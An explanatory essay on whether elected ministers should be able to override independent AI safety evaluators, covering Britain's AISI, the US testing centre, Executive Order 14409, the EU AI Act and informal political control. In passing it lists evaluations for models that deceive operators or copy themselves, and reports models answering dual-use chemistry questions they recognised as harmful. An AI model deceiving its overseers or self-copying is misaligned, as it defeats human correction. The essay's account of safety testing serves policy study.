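# Ministerial override of independent AI evaluators and the risk of politicised safety verdicts

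## Who tests advanced AI models, and what their verdicts can do

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, and sometimes afterwards, outside organisations called evaluators may test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice towards a chemical weapon. They also look for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent misuse of those abilities, and report what they find. Some evaluators are government institutes. Britain founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023, and the United States has a much smaller centre inside its standards agency. Others are third-party evaluators, which are not part of the developer or the government.

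A government institute works for politicians, and sooner or later a minister or president will dislike what it concludes about a model, perhaps because the model matters to the economy or to an ally. Someone will then ask whether elected leaders should have an override power, meaning a legal power to set the conclusion aside. The main argument for this power is democratic control, since voters can remove a minister but not a scientist. Opponents fear that safety judgements would start to follow political interests, and that nobody would then believe them. At the end of 2026, an evaluator's conclusions mostly have no legal force, although both sides assume that they have some force.

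### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation begins when the developer lets the evaluator's staff query the model, ideally some time before release. Some tests need more than ordinary access. A model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it, so testers also like to have a version with the refusals switched off.

Testers then probe for dangerous abilities. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out what the British government wanted to test. One group of abilities was "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, and covered help with cybercrime, with biology and chemistry, and with acquiring weapons. Another concerned loss of control, for example whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene. The government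 also wanted tests of effects on society, such as manipulation and bias, some of which appear only once the public is using a model.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a recent dual-use test that the private company Scale AI built with the US government's centre. Its 600 chemistry questions cover matters such as molecular design and synthesis, and could be asked by a chemist doing legitimate work or by someone trying to make a poison. Scale kept the questions secret so that no model could have seen them in training, and put them to roughly 30 frontier models. The models typically got about half of them right, and the best got about 67%. Models often recognised that a question had a harmful use but in most cases answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit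 low, but found no such pattern.

A quiz of this kind measures knowledge. Governments mostly want to know about uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than without it. The direct way to measure uplift is to set two groups the same task, let only one of them use the model, and compare how they do. The method is still unsettled. On 24 November 2026 the US centre asked for public comment on a draft about it, under the heading NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

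Testers check safeguards by attacking the whole system as a criminal would, by hand or with automated tools. They also examine single components, such as a filter that screens questions, more closely than an outsider could.

All of these tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. A working cyberattack proves that the model can write one, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities or assure anyone that its safeguards worked. An evaluator can therefore usually be surer that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, which matters for any proposal to require models to pass a safety test.

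When testing ends, the evaluator usually reports to the developer first, because the developer can still repair a safeguard before release. An evaluator that is part of the government also reports to the government. Publication is optional. The British plan was to share results with policymakers, companies, foreign partners and the public "as appropriate", and the American centre stopped publishing its reports in 2026.

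Findings, verdicts and decisions are easy to confuse. A finding states what the tests showed and how sure the evaluator is, for example that the best model answered 67% of DualChem's questions correctly. A verdict, such as that the model is too dangerous for release, requires a standard as well as a score. Keeping the model off the market would be a decision. Scale reported only the finding. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the report and "ultimately make the policy decisions".

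### Where the evaluators sit

AISI answers to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham divided that department's functions among others. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. On AISI's website, the footer beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's two directors posted on 30 November, still names the old department. The fact sheet is the better authority, and the Cabinet Office has since acted as AISI's parent department. In September it announced a change in the institute's leadership in *Dr Jade Leung appointed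 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had until then been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

The government fills AISI's senior posts. AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so no statute sets who chooses its head or for how long. The government also funds it. In 2023 it put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that grew into AISI, and it promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

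Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting head since July. The president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent, so a presidential appointee currently runs the centre. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, which would put AISI's budget at around $80 million.

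The same report calls the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but it is hard to see what secures that independence. In June 2026 the centre still had no statute of its own, and a House committee advanced a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would give it one, as the title of Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) indicates. A government can reorganise a body that has no statute without asking the legislature. The same is true of AISI, as Burnham's reshuffle shows.

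Private evaluators do not work for ministers, though a government that commissions a test can still choose its subject. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is known for measuring how long a task, in human working time, an AI agent can complete by itself. It has its own board and relies mostly on donations. Apollo Research, which developed around AISI in London, tests models for deceptive behaviour, among other things. Scale, a commercial company, built DualChem under a joint research agreement with the government, which chose chemistry as the subject.

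Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have followed Britain in setting up bodies like AISI, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Several use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

### Testing by invitation

Access is the weak point of the arrangement, because AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. In 2023 the leading developers pledged to give AISI's predecessor "priority access", and the government said it would seek the same for AISI. The developers made that pledge to a prime minister who has since left office, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could make it binding.

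This arrangement worked well enough for almost three years, despite having little to support it. Then, on 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. A senior official explained that the developers are "American companies" and that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said it was working with the US government to widen access as fast as it could. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted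 a model.

The US administration gave way on 11 October, 17 days after the first report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Daily Telegraph, reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release without defying the president. Nobody had overruled a British verdict, but the administration's request to two companies had left AISI for 17 days without any assurance that it would see their new models.

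American evaluators also depend on goodwill. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements left out some frontier developers and made no provision for informing the public about the tests.

### Executive Order 14409

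President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 covers model testing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

In clause (a), Trump put three departments in charge of evaluation: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cyber agency, CISA. They had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War. The three lead departments consult the Commerce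 Department, through NIST, on the scheme as a whole, but Commerce is not among those the NSA director must consult on designating models. The order does not mention CAISI, as it then was. It also does not mention chemical weapons, biological weapons or loss of control, so it covers only part of what AISI tests for.

Clause (b) provides for a voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether its model is over the threshold, and may work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer may also give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get the model. Public release is a separate step, for which the order sets no waiting period.

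The results come from a classified process and go to the government. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase the British plan also uses. The order imposes no duty to publish.

Clause (c) bars agencies from reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. If the NSA tested a model and found that it could take down a power grid, officials could tell the developer, ask it to wait, or steer the choice of early partners, but they could not use the order to stop the release. The Congressional Research Service also noted that a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to catch the danger. The order provided no new funding.

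The US government can still stop a model. The same analysts mention that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which they treat as a different approach from the order's. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it does not approve releases by private companies. Both accounts may be accurate, since a government can pressure a company without issuing an approval. In either case, the executive acted on its own initiative and not because an evaluator's verdict obliged it to.

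Later American steps have stayed voluntary. In the autumn the White House agreed an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would check that they were doing it.

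### What there would be to override

In Britain, AISI's evaluations have very little force. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated in 2023 that AISI "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would have no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations were not to be pass/fail tests. In the terms used above, AISI was set up to produce findings, not verdicts. A minister who thinks the institute is wrong about a model has no ruling to set aside and can simply do nothing, because the developer decides when to release the model.

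The American order comes closer to a formal ruling, because the director of the NSA has to declare whether a model is "covered". But the director serves under the Secretary of War and the president, so a president who disagrees can make that known without an override clause. The designation also leads only to a voluntary process.

The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, so the same institution evaluates the model and acts on the result.

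Elsewhere, the question of override is mostly about laws that do not exist yet, though legislators are considering some. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. In Britain, calls for regulation have grown louder, and AISI has had to tread carefully among them, as Taylor (2026) put it in *The UK's AI Security Institute*. If one of these efforts succeeds, the law could bar a company from releasing a frontier model until an evaluator has found it safe enough.

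If the law required AI models to pass a safety evaluation before release, evaluators would need a right of access, since a company could otherwise escape the test by declining it. They would also need a written standard, and they would have to give verdicts, which AISI was told not to do. A developer whose model failed would then have a verdict to challenge in court. At present, if an evaluator is slow or unsure, the model is released anyway. Under such a law, the same delay or doubt would block the release, and because the tests cannot show that a danger is absent, some doubt would count against every model evaluated.

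A minister could then no longer disagree with a verdict by doing nothing. The law would have to specify whether the verdict is final or an elected politician may replace it, for example when an ally urgently needs a model that failed or when the security services fear one that passed. If a politician may replace the verdict, the law would also have to specify which part: the evaluator's account of what the tests showed, its judgement that the model is not safe enough, or only the consequence that follows.

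## Findings, verdicts and decisions: what exactly would be overruled

When a model fails a legally required evaluation, a minister who wants it released anyway could accept the evaluator's account of the danger and allow the release, loosen the standard until the model passes, or press the evaluator to report a smaller danger. The model reaches the public in every case, but the three options differ in how much the public knows about the danger and who has to answer for the release.

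Splitting an evaluation into four steps makes these options easier to compare. The first two steps, measuring what the model can do and estimating the resulting risk, produce the findings. The third, comparing that risk with a threshold, produces the verdict. The fourth, taking action, is the decision.

### One model, four steps

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator wants to know whether a new model would help novices with a laboratory task needed to make a biological weapon. It recruits 80 people with no laboratory training and sets them a harmless task of similar difficulty. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Four of the 40 people without the model succeed, and ten of the 40 with it. The model has raised the success rate from 10% to 25%.

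A minister can properly influence an evaluator's measurement before it begins, for example by asking for tests of biological risks before cyber risks, or by paying for 400 volunteers instead of 80. Afterwards, the minister can ask another team to repeat the trial, but cannot change how many people succeeded in the first one.

To estimate how many attacks the model would lead to, the evaluator has to combine the measurement with assumptions about the world outside the laboratory. Suppose four untrained groups try to make such a weapon each year, all of them would use the model, and one in 50 of those that master this task would carry out an attack. Without the model, the expected number of attacks a year is 4 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.008, or one in 125 years. With the model, it is 4 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.02, or one in 50 years. The model therefore adds 0.012 expected attacks a year.

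Ministers have more to contribute to this estimate, because the figure of four groups would probably come from the intelligence services, which report to them. If the services have evidence that there are only three, the evaluator ought to hear it. But lowering the figure would also be a convenient way to change the result, since with three groups the model adds only 0.009 attacks a year, and few people outside government could check the figure. A minister may therefore supply evidence, but the evaluator has to remain free to reject it.

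Suppose the law forbids the release of any model that would add more than 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. This model would add 0.012, so it fails, but it would have passed with three groups instead of four. Applying the threshold is arithmetic, but setting it is a political decision, because no experiment can settle whether a country should accept one extra attack a century in return for a model that may also speed up the search for vaccines. Elected politicians can properly set the threshold and change it. If they raise it to 0.015 the week after this model fails, people will suspect they did it to let this model through, but at least the change is visible and applies to the next model too.

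A minister has the most discretion over what action to take. The government could ban the model, delay it until the developer has improved the safeguards, or allow it only in vetted laboratories. It could also permit a full release because an ally needs the model or because a foreign company has already published an equally dangerous one. These reasons may be good or bad, but they don't change what the 80 volunteers did.

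### The case for leaving findings alone

The example suggests a simple rule that ministers may overrule decisions but never findings. This rule fits an old ideal of value-free science. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, explains that the ideal bars non-scientific values from any judgement of how well evidence supports a claim, but allows them to influence which topics scientists study. By the same logic, a minister may tell the evaluator to examine biology but may not overrule what it finds.

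The rule also has practical justifications. Winning an election gives a politician the authority to decide which risks the country should run, but no insight into what happened in a laboratory. A minister who releases the model and leaves the findings intact also has to explain to voters why the benefits are worth an extra 0.012 attacks a year, and voters can judge that explanation. A minister who has the findings rewritten doesn't have to explain anything, because the record no longer shows the danger.

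The developer's engineers also need the findings to repair the safeguards, and health services need them to prepare for an attack. A government that releases a dangerous model for good reasons still wants both groups to know it is dangerous.

The rule is harder to apply to verdicts. Where the threshold is a number, the verdict follows from the findings, and a minister who rejects it must either dispute a finding or change the threshold. But laws often use words such as "serious" or "unacceptable". An evaluator that has to decide whether a rise from 10% to 25% is "serious" is making part of the political judgement, and a minister can disagree with that part without denying any fact. The case for letting ministers replace verdicts is therefore stronger when the standard is vague.

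### Inductive risk

The rule assumes that findings are free of political judgement. Some philosophers of science have disputed this for more than 70 years.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job and requires ethical judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that level of certainty was high enough.

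Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The made-up trial carries a lot of this risk, because it has only eighty volunteers and luck may explain some of the difference between the groups. By the usual approximation, a 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from −1 to 31 percentage points. An evaluator that follows the common 95% convention would have to report that the trial has not shown any effect. If it used a 90% interval, which runs from 1 to 29 points, it could report that the model helps.

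The data don't determine which convention to use. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes the consequences of the choice in studies of toxic chemicals. A stricter standard produces more false negatives, which harm the public by making dangerous chemicals look safe, and fewer false positives, which make industry pay for needless regulation. A bigger study reduces both kinds of error but costs more. Douglas cites about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats. An AI evaluator with only a few weeks of access to a model before release may be limited more by time than by money.

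The problem returns when the evaluator compares its estimate with the threshold. If the small number of volunteers is the only source of doubt, there is a probability of roughly 60% that the model exceeds the limit of 0.01 attacks a year. Whether that is enough to fail it depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *q* be the probability that a model exceeds the limit, *P* the harm of wrongly passing it, and *B* the harm of wrongly blocking it. Failing the model is the better choice when *q* × *P* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *B*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *P*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the evaluator should fail any model with a *q* above 50%, so this one fails. If wrongly passing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking it, the cut-off falls to 10%. But somebody who expects the model to save many lives may think wrongly blocking it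 is twice as bad as wrongly passing it. For that person the cut-off is 67%, and the model passes on the same evidence.

### Three readings of the same slides

The evaluator may not avoid these problems by reporting only the raw counts, four out of 40 and ten out of 40. Rudner's argument concerns the acceptance of hypotheses, and a count hardly looks like a hypothesis, but Douglas's main contribution is to show that the problems can start earlier, with the counts themselves.

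In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. American regulators relied heavily on the results for the livers of the female rats. Pathologists examined those livers on slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, which had an interest in weaker limits on dioxin. They looked at the same slides each time. The numbers of rats that they judged to have liver tumours, as Douglas gives them, were:

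| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose, the 1980 count is three times the 1990 count. The counts could differ this much without anyone cheating, because some growths were borderline. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls fewer borderline growths cancerous will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers. Working blind could not keep the pathologists from knowing what was at stake, because rats on the two higher doses had other liver damage that revealed the dose. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading.

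The table also shows that the pathologists' judgement greatly changed the size of the effect but did not eliminate it. In all three readings, rats given the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than untreated rats, while rats given the lowest dose did not.

An uplift trial has borderline cases too, such as a volunteer who produces an impure sample, and graders have to decide whether these count as successes. If they had failed two doubtful cases among the ten successes in the model group, the success rate would have been 20%, and the model would have added 0.008 attacks a year and passed. A minister cannot change the number of successes, but graders could honestly count eight or ten depending on how strict they are.

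### What the argument does and does not permit

If evaluators' values enter their findings, a minister might reasonably ask why those values should prevail over the voters'. When an unelected evaluator insists on 95% confidence before reporting a danger, it is making a choice about public safety.

But inductive risk does not justify a minister in rewriting a finding. Douglas distinguishes between a direct and an indirect role for values. Values may directly settle some decisions, such as whether to run an experiment on people. In judging evidence, they may only help decide how much is enough, given the consequences of error. They are never evidence themselves, and Douglas writes that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. A minister who tells the evaluator that missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm is giving values their indirect role. But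 a minister who asks for a lower number because the developer is about to open a factory in a marginal constituency is treating a political preference as evidence.

Several philosophers have tried to keep scientists out of value judgements altogether. One proposal is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to accept or reject it. Rudner replied that to report a probability of 60% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 60%, so the scientist still makes a value judgement. But Richard Jeffrey, who defended the proposal in 1956, thought scientists could assign probabilities without accepting anything. And even if Rudner is right, an evaluator that reports "about 60%" leaves the minister much more to decide than one that reports "dangerous".

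Governments do receive advice that states its own uncertainty. In November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control it. Their warning began "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". Burnham read the sentence to a committee of MPs, including the caveat, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The uncertainty did not stop him from making a decision, and he went on to call for action.

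The philosopher Ernan McMullin held, similarly, that those who apply the science should weigh the consequences. Douglas replies that people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative, so scientists share the responsibility if they are wrong. Douglas also argues that many of the choices lie so deep in the work that no minister ever hears of them. Ministers can weigh a probability of 60%, but hardly any will ask how the graders treated impure samples.

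Evaluators can partly address this second point by publishing the result under several sets of assumptions, counting the doubtful samples as successes and then as failures, and assuming that three, four or five groups attempt an attack each year. The made-up model would pass under some of these and fail under others, and anyone could see which. Reporting the full uncertainty makes findings more honest, but it doesn't make decisions harder to manipulate, because a minister who wants a particular answer can choose it from the list.

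Another reply to the inductive-risk argument is to let elected bodies make the value judgements before the tests begin. They would need to set both a limit on risk and how sure the evaluator must be that a model exceeds the limit or stays below it. For example, a law could set the limit at one extra attack a century and fail any model with more than a 10% chance of exceeding it. The evaluator would then be applying a level of caution that politicians had chosen without knowing which company would suffer.

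*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)*, an American proposal, partly follows this approach. Federal agencies would agree on a common scale of hazard levels for AI, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards at each level. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Independent examiners would then verify the safeguards. However, agencies such as NIST would draw up the levels, so elected politicians would make the important choices only if Congress or the president approved them.

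Rules made in advance cannot cover everything. No legislature will write down how to grade an impure sample, and a new kind of model may bring a danger for which no threshold exists. Evaluators will therefore keep some discretion, and it is reasonable to have them state their grading rules before they see any results. The simple rule then needs one amendment. Ministers should not alter findings after the tests, but they may properly help decide beforehand how cautious the findings should be.

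### Separate investigators: the NTSB

Governments divide these steps differently, and the separation is clearest in American transport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents, determines the probable cause by a vote of its members, and recommends changes. It cannot ground an aircraft type or write a safety rule. Those powers belong to the Department of Transportation and its agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board was originally attached to the department, but Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s because an investigator may have to conclude that the department's own rules contributed to a crash.

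The department can reject a recommendation, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The answer must state whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it, or refuse it, and must give detailed reasons for a refusal. The board makes both the recommendation and the answer public. Because recommendations are not binding, nobody needs a power to override them. The Secretary's decision also leaves the board's account of the cause unchanged.

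The weakness of the model is that the public may wait a long time for action. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on board. By the end of the year the NTSB had recommended reducing the flammable vapour in airliners' tanks. The FAA's advisers at first judged the available technology too expensive for its benefits, and the agency did not adopt a rule requiring the reduction until 2008. Its concern about cost was legitimate, and the division of labour leaves such judgements to the department, but aircraft with the hazard flew for another 12 years.

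An AI evaluator on this pattern would publish its findings on the made-up model and might recommend a delay until the developer had strengthened the safeguards. A minister would have to accept or refuse in writing, with reasons. This would suit AISI's present role fairly well, since AISI does not decide on releases either. But the NTSB has a legal right to the wreckage and the records, while AISI sees a model only if the developer agrees. An AI evaluator must also often predict harm that nobody has yet seen, and a minister can dismiss a prediction more easily than the NTSB's explanation of a crash that has happened. The 90-day limit would also be far too long for a model that its developer plans to release in two weeks, unless the release had to wait for the minister's answer.

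### One institution: the European Commission

The European Union gives most of the steps to the European Commission, and outside experts have a formal role mainly at the start. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel under the AI Act. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the developer. Under *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts (2025)*, an alert must give reasons and have the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members.

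The Commission decides what happens next. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 90* says it can assess the matter and take appropriate measures. The legal text uses the word "may" and sets no deadline. The Commission has to inform a board of member state representatives before it uses its powers to assess an alert, but it can decide not to act even if the panel disagrees.

If the Commission acts, it can demand documents and access to the model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may come from the panel, to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *Article 90*, the Act's provisions on alerts have applied since 2 August 2026.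 The Commission's powers to evaluate models and enforce the rules apply from the same day.

In the made-up case, the panel might read about the trial and send an alert. The Commission would decide whether to run its own trial, how many groups to assume, how much risk to tolerate, and what to do about the model. It would have no outside verdict to overrule. This arrangement is faster, and a developer cannot exploit disagreements between an evaluator and the regulator. But if the Commission wanted to spare a European developer, it could judge the risk acceptable, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had disagreed with the science or disliked the consequences. The panel's alert would be the best evidence, provided the public could see it.

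The Act does fix one threshold in advance, presuming that a model has the abilities associated with systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check this number, which makes it hard to manipulate. But it measures the size of the training run, not the danger, and a model below the threshold could still help a novice with dangerous laboratory work.

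### Government thresholds, independent checks

British MPs have proposed a third division. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by a House of Commons committee with members from three parties, holds that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Research institutions would inform those decisions. (Why elected people should have the last word is a question for the argument from democratic control.)

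The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and several correspond closely to the four steps. Britain has no definitions of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds, so there is nothing to compare an estimate with. Developers do not have to supply evidence of safety before release or have their claims independently verified, so the measurements and estimates may come from the company that profits from the model. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment, so a bad result need not lead to any action. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public assessment of a model differs from the company's.

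If these gaps were filled, politicians would set the threshold, independent experts would check the findings, and public authorities could stop a model. Burnham has taken up part of this. On 30 November the prime minister set out four principles for international agreement. Under one of them, independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage their risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed its report. But Burnham did not mention a power to halt a release when he described them. These checks would produce better findings, but the developer could still release the model.

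A law could put the committee's principle of "Government, accountable to Parliament" into practice in two quite different ways. Ministers could set thresholds for all models in regulations, and an independent body could apply them. A minister who wanted to release the made-up model would then have to raise the limit above 0.012 for every developer, in front of Parliament. Or ministers could decide case by case whether a model's risk was acceptable, with the evaluator's findings as advice. The minister would then only need to approve one release, and Parliament might hear of it afterwards. Neither arrangement would change the evaluator's findings. A separate override power would matter a great deal under the first arrangement, because it would let a minister make an exception without changing the rule. Under the second it would be unnecessary, because the minister would already be making the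 verdict.

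## Control without an override power: posts, money, reporting lines and secrecy

A minister who wants a different verdict can often get one without overruling the evaluator. The government may appoint the evaluator's head, pay its staff, read its drafts and decide what it can publish, and each of these powers gives ministers a chance to influence a verdict before the public hears it. This informal control needs no new law and is harder to detect than an override, which leaves a document with a minister's name on it. The best-documented example is from the US government's testing centre in 2026, although several important facts about it are still secret.

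### Four tests of independence

NASA has a separate programme to check the most critical software that its spacecraft and astronauts depend on, and it judges the programme's independence from the developers in three respects. Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem instead of relying on the developers' analysis. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the checks, chooses what to examine and when, and reports its results without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget and so can't stop an awkward analysis by moving its funding elsewhere.

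The checkers still belong to NASA, but they are independent because the manager whose software they judge has no control over them. A government AI institute could pass the same tests while remaining part of the state, provided the politicians with a stake in its verdicts had no control over it. That is difficult to arrange, because a president or prime minister who promotes the AI industry has a stake in nearly every verdict and also heads the hierarchy the institute belongs to.

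NASA's tests concern reports to managers inside the agency. An AI evaluator's findings also matter to hospitals, customers and voters, so a fourth test is whether the evaluator is free to publish.

A government can weaken technical independence by controlling what the evaluator knows. In the imaginary bioweapons trial, the model would have passed if the intelligence services had reported three groups instead of four. The government can also prescribe the test questions, or give a whole category of tests to another agency.

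Managerial control works mainly through appointments and dismissals. The head of an evaluator influences how strictly graders treat doubtful cases, and in the imaginary trial two doubtful samples were enough to turn a fail into a pass. A minister might get the same result without ever mentioning the samples, either by appointing a lenient head or by dismissing a strict one, since the successor would know about the dismissal. Most successors would deny that this affected them, and many would be right, so outsiders can seldom prove that it did.

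Money can change a verdict even if everyone at the evaluator is honest. Suppose the model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 25%, and the evaluator reports a danger only if the difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 400 volunteers, the evaluator has about a 98% chance of detecting the effect. With 80 volunteers the chance is about 44%, and with 40 it is about 25%. If a government pays for 80 volunteers instead of 400, the evaluator will probably not report the danger.

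A government that controls publication can hold back one report or all of them. If it holds back only the alarming ones, people who know that a test took place may guess the result from the silence. Holding back every report removes that clue. A general halt treats companies equally and interferes with no particular finding, but it also makes later interference much harder to discover.

### April to July 2026: two directors and a halt to reports

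In April 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The company had fallen out with the administration over military use of its models. The evidence about the motive is second-hand. Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary, mentions the same explanation only as something many people believe.

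The dismissal was probably not a punishment for an unwelcome verdict, since Burns can hardly have delivered one in four days. A government might also have a respectable reason for not wanting a former employee of one developer to judge that company's models and its competitors'. But the dismissal showed the centre's staff how quickly the White House could remove Burns or any later director.

After Chris Fall took over, the centre seemed to be gaining influence for a few weeks. On 1 May it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had signed new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing these agreements and, Transformer reported, did not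 explain why. The deletion made it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had agreed to, though it may mean little, since testing continued.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the classified testing of cyber abilities to agencies other than CAISI. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to continue testing and to work with other agencies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

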